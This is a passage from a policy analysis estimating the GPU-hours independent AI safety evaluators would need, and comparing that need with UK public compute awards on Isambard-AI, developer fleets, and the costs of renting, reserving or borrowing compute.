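Full fine-tuning needs 16 TB, which would take 42 Isambard-AI nodes. *Going fast* (Gilham, 2024) reports that the machine's entire first phase was that size. A Gateway project on that many nodes would use up its 10,000 GPU-hours in two and a half days.

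The RL run is only slightly over Gateway's limit. LoRA cuts the run to 11,400 GPU-hours, and Gateway's one-time extension would raise the limit to 15,000. Zenith's faster chips could also make up the difference. These options would not be enough if the run took 40,000 GPU-hours, which is possible based on DeepSeek's figures.

None of the UK's routes fits that larger run. It is too big for Gateway and too small for open access, and the 20,000-hour Rapid Access route is only for companies with products. The evaluator could combine several jobs into one open-access proposal, but would have to wait for the next call. The last one closed on 17 July 2026, according to the government's *AI open access call*.

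Training the one-layer dictionary uses only 4% of the largest award, but it needs 82 Isambard-AI chips at once to have enough memory. With that many chips, it takes about 26 days. The call imposes usage quotas over a project's lifetime, so a team should ask before applying whether it can use most of its hours in one month.

The activations for all 60 layers won't fit in Isambard-AI's storage, so the team would have to collect them again for each layer, which adds about 220,000 GPU-hours. With sparse kernels, the total is about 730,000 GPU-hours, still within the largest award.

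### How many projects Isambard-AI could support

If Isambard-AI ran nonstop for a year, its 47.7 million GPU-hours would be enough for any one of these:

- 15 sets of dictionaries for all layers, without sparse kernels
- 143 RL campaigns of $1 million each
- about 870 one-layer dictionaries
- about 3,700 RL runs

But most of that time isn't open to applicants. The *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, or 17% of a year's capacity, which is enough for five awards of the largest size. If safety evaluators received every hour, they could run 24 of the million-dollar RL campaigns or train two sets of dictionaries for all layers.

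Evaluators would also compete with other users for time on the machine. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* says each start-up the fund backs can get up to 1 million GPU-hours. Ten start-ups using the full amount would use more GPU-hours than the whole open-access call offers.

So the machine is large enough for a serious programme of outside evaluation. What evaluators lack is a regular share of it.

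### How sensitive the results are

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the case with ten times as many parameters, the active parameters also grow tenfold, and the width and the number of layers each grow by a factor of 2.15. In the case with newer chips, each chip has two and a half times the speed of an H100 at the same utilisation.

| GPU-hours for | Basic estimate | Model ten times larger | Utilisation halved | Five failures per success | Newer chips |
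|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 15 runs | 280 | 2,800 | 560 | 1,700 | 110 |
| One RL run | 12,800 | 128,000 | 25,600 | 77,000 | 5,100 |
| Dictionary for one layer | 55,000 | 147,000 | 109,000 | 328,000 | 22,000 |
| Dictionaries for all layers | 3.1 million | 14.2 million | 6.1 million | 18 million | 1.2 million |
| All layers, sparse kernels | 514,000 | 2.4 million | 1 million | 3.1 million | 206,000 |
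| Evaluation campaign | 55,600 | 556,000 | 111,000 | 334,000 | 22,000 |

If the model were ten times larger, the RL run would be far too large for Gateway, and the evaluation campaign would be too large for a usual NAIRR award. Training dictionaries for all layers would no longer fit within the largest UK award, even with sparse kernels. A single dictionary would need less than three times as much compute, because its training compute depends on the model's width. Fine-tuning would still fit within Gateway's GPU-hour limit, but the weights alone would fill more than 200 Isambard-AI chips.

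**Halving utilisation** changes only the RL result, as the run would no longer fit Gateway even with the extension. The basic estimate assumes 30% utilisation for training, which may be optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15 to 35% for ordinary training on H800s, so the halved figure of 15% is at the bottom of that range.

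For RL, their article gives 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. The worked example here comes to 13% for generation and training together, within the first range but above the second. At 5%, the run would take 34,000 GPU-hours, close to the upper estimate based on DeepSeek's figures.

**If five runs fail for each success**, every job needs six times as much compute. The one-layer dictionary and the evaluation campaign become too large for a usual NAIRR award but still fit the largest UK one. Dictionaries for all layers no longer fit, even with sparse kernels. Five failures may be too many to assume for supervised fine-tuning, since the 15 runs already include a search for good settings.

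On newer chips, the RL run fits within Gateway's limit on Zenith. The compute needed for the full set of dictionaries drops below 1.4 million GPU-hours, but the open-access call covers only Isambard-AI's older chips, and Horizon's largest award is 1 million GPU-hours. The gain in text generation also depends on memory speed, so RL and evaluation runs may not speed up by the full factor.

Newer chips are also the only change that helps an academic project with memory. Four of the chips in Zenith together have about 1,240 GB of memory, enough for LoRA over the reference model's weights in 4-bit form, so a university group with four such chips could do the fine-tuning job without an award.

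The million-dollar campaign isn't in the table because its budget is fixed. At the basic estimate, that budget covers 26 RL runs. If five runs fail for every one that succeeds, about four of those 26 will succeed. For a model ten times larger, the budget covers two runs.

In every column, supervised fine-tuning needs less than a third of a Gateway award, the one-layer dictionary and the evaluation campaign need less than half of the largest UK award, and no current award covers dictionaries for all layers without sparse kernels. The RL result is the least certain because the basic estimate is close to the Gateway limit.

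### What developers have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used in December 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which convert other chips to H100s by peak speed.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Multiple of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 320 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 290 |
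| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 220 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 180 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 110 |

OpenAI's figure is among the better supported because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can use. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between AI research and other business.

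The difference has probably grown since then. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about four times as much compute at the end of 2026 as a year earlier. That would give OpenAI nearly 7 million H100-equivalents.

The computing power of the largest single data centre has grown quickly too, doubling every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Which site is now the largest depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 at about 946. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity, and a Huawei site in China as having 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

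Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2, which is about 15 times as large, has about 1.2 million. At full speed, Colossus 2 could do a year of Isambard-AI's work in less than two days. Even after its planned twentyfold expansion, the UK's AI Research Resource would have about a tenth of Colossus 2's current computing power.

### How developers divide their compute

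Comparing whole fleets exaggerates the gap in research compute, because developers also use their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025. Half of its December fleet is still 160 times the size of Isambard-AI.

Most research compute goes to work other than training the models that companies release. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs. A final training run is one that produces a released model, rather than a smaller run that tests whether a method will work. The last two columns convert the spending to GPU-hours at $3 each.

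| Company and period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs | GPU-hours | Years of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 1.7 billion | 35 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 72 million | 1.5 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 47 million | 1 |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. The spending figures for the Chinese companies come from their stock-market filings, while OpenAI's are estimates. MiniMax's percentage depends heavily on the cost of its video models, and would fall to about 12% without them. All of these percentages are shares of spending, and the experiments' share of computation may be smaller because experiments tend to use processors less efficiently than final training runs.

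As a rough check, training the reference model on 20 trillion tokens would take 5.6 million GPU-hours, or about six weeks on all of Isambard-AI. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who leads the Isambard project, similarly said in TechInformed that the machine could train a latest-generation model in "a few weeks". If the final run is 10 to 23% of the research programme's compute, the whole programme would take 25 to 58 million GPU-hours. MiniMax, whose M1 model has nearly as many active parameters as the reference model, falls inside that range.

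A public machine the size of Isambard-AI could therefore support the research of a small developer if it were used for nothing else, but it would need 35 years to supply the compute OpenAI bought for research in 2024.

### Two standards for a technical peer

A technical peer is an outside evaluator who can do the same kind of work as a developer's researchers. The compute needed depends on whether the evaluator has to match one of the developer's studies or its whole research programme.

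The case for using a single study is that developers base their safety claims on particular studies. OpenAI relied partly on one RL study when it decided to release gpt-oss-120b. An evaluator able to repeat and vary that training could have checked the result more thoroughly than METR did in its review, even with a tiny fraction of OpenAI's total compute.

Repeating a study can also take less compute than doing it the first time. Denain and Wu point out that a company learning from the leaders what works should be able to skip many experiments and use more of its compute for final runs. The evidence for this is weak, since MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai doesn't. An evaluator would save compute this way only if the developer disclosed its settings, including the ones that failed.

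Without that information, the evaluator also needs compute for exploration. The three companies spent $3.40 to $9.40 on other R&D compute for every dollar they spent on final training runs. If an RL study needs the same proportions, the worked example grows from 12,800 GPU-hours to between 57,000 and 133,000, which still fits within a large NAIRR award.

The case for matching the whole programme is that an evaluator who can only repeat a developer's studies will miss dangers that the developer never looked for. Such an evaluator will also depend on the developer's methods, which may be too weak to bring out a hidden ability. Developing better methods takes many experiments, some of them large. Epoch AI explains that companies often need a lot of compute to find out whether a method still works at scale. But it also suggests that small companies can partly make up for a lack of compute with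 better ideas, citing DeepSeek as an example.

However, developers use much of their research compute to make their models more capable, and an evaluator doesn't need to match that. A fairer version of this standard would count only the compute developers use for safety research and testing, but Epoch's estimates don't separate that from other research.

For an individual evaluator, the more useful test is whether it has enough compute to match one study, provided the evaluator can choose the study and explore different settings. For outside research as a whole, the wider standard of developing new methods at full scale is a better test. If no group outside the developers has enough compute to do that, outsiders will keep checking answers to questions that developers chose.

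### What one evaluator would need for a year

Suppose an evaluator wants to do several studies a year on models the size of the reference model, and choose the subjects itself. A reasonable programme might be:

| Work in one year | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Four supervised fine-tuning projects, 15 runs each | 1,100 |
| Three RL runs of 1,000 steps | 38,400 |
| One dictionary for one layer, 16 million features | 54,700 |
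| Two evaluation campaigns | 111,200 |
| 46% extra for failed work | 94,500 |
| Total | about 300,000 |

This equals 34 H100s running all year, but the dictionary needs 104 at once. The estimate includes six engineers and researchers at $25,000 a month each, or $1.8 million a year. Staff therefore cost twice as much as the compute, even when the evaluator rents every GPU.

Renting GPUs for 300,000 GPU-hours at $3 an hour costs $900,000. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists rates from $1.49 to $6.98, which would put the total between $450,000 and $2.1 million. The cheapest offers may not include the fast connections that large jobs need.

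A one-year contract would protect the evaluator from price rises, but reserving all 104 GPUs would cost $2.1 million even at the $2.35 per GPU-hour reported in Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*, and they would sit idle two-thirds of the time. Reserving a few machines and renting the rest when needed should be much cheaper.

**A reserved share of a public machine.** The evaluator's 300,000 GPU-hours are 0.6% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity. Spreading the machine's £225 million cost over five years of constant use gives about £0.94 per GPU-hour, or £283,000 a year for the evaluator's share (about $370,000 at an assumed $1.30 to the pound).

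This figure may leave out some running costs. UKRI says the government will have invested over £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. Even if Isambard-AI accounted for all £350 million over five years, the evaluator's share would cost only about $570,000. Idle time would raise both figures. Gilham's comparison with commercial prices values the main part of the machine much higher, at $578 million a year, but it uses Amazon's 2024 list price of about $12.50 per GPU-hour. At $3 per GPU-hour, the same chips would cost $139 million a year.

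The University of Bristol keeps about 5% of Isambard-AI for its own research, according to TechInformed, which sets a precedent for giving evaluators a permanent share. A share of the same size would supply 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, enough for eight evaluators of this size, at a cost of about £2.3 million. Sharing would also be better than giving each evaluator a few chips of its own. One evaluator needs 34 chips on average, which is too few to hold the dictionary, but the evaluators could take turns using many of the 272 chips in a 5% share.

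In its introduction to the AI Safety Institute, the UK government said that running evaluations will depend on access to compute, and referred to Isambard-AI (quoted in slides from the German computing centre NHR@FAU, 2024). Reserving a share of compute for independent evaluators would extend this reasoning to people outside government.

The government could also pay for commercial cloud services. In July 2026, its *Cloud access call* offered about 20 small and medium-sized businesses up to £400,000 each. At $3 per GPU-hour, the maximum award would buy about 173,000 hours, more than half the hours in this programme. Projects could get help from software engineers too, which might be as useful to an evaluator as the GPUs. But the call was open for only a week, and only to registered businesses.

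If the developer supplies the compute, it could cost the evaluator nothing and the developer very little. OpenAI's December 2025 fleet could supply 300,000 GPU-hours in about ten minutes. Even at $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $900,000, less than 0.002% of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

| Source of compute | Yearly compute cost | Who pays for compute | Evaluator's total with staff |
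|---|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | $900,000 ($450,000–2.1 million) | the evaluator | $2.7 million |
| Reserved public share | $370,000–570,000 | the government | $1.8 million |
| Developer's GPUs | up to $900,000 | the developer | $1.8 million or less |

The rented version would take up a third of METR's reported 2025 operating budget of about $8.2 million. A smaller group would probably need a grant for it. Using the developer's compute could also save on staff, and it is the only one of the three options that works for a closed model without moving the weights.

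The disadvantage is that the developer can limit the experiments or withdraw the compute. An agreement that promises a fixed number of GPU-hours for experiments the evaluator chooses would reduce that problem at almost no cost to the developer. The evaluator would still need some compute of its own to repeat the methods on open models and to keep working if the agreement ended.
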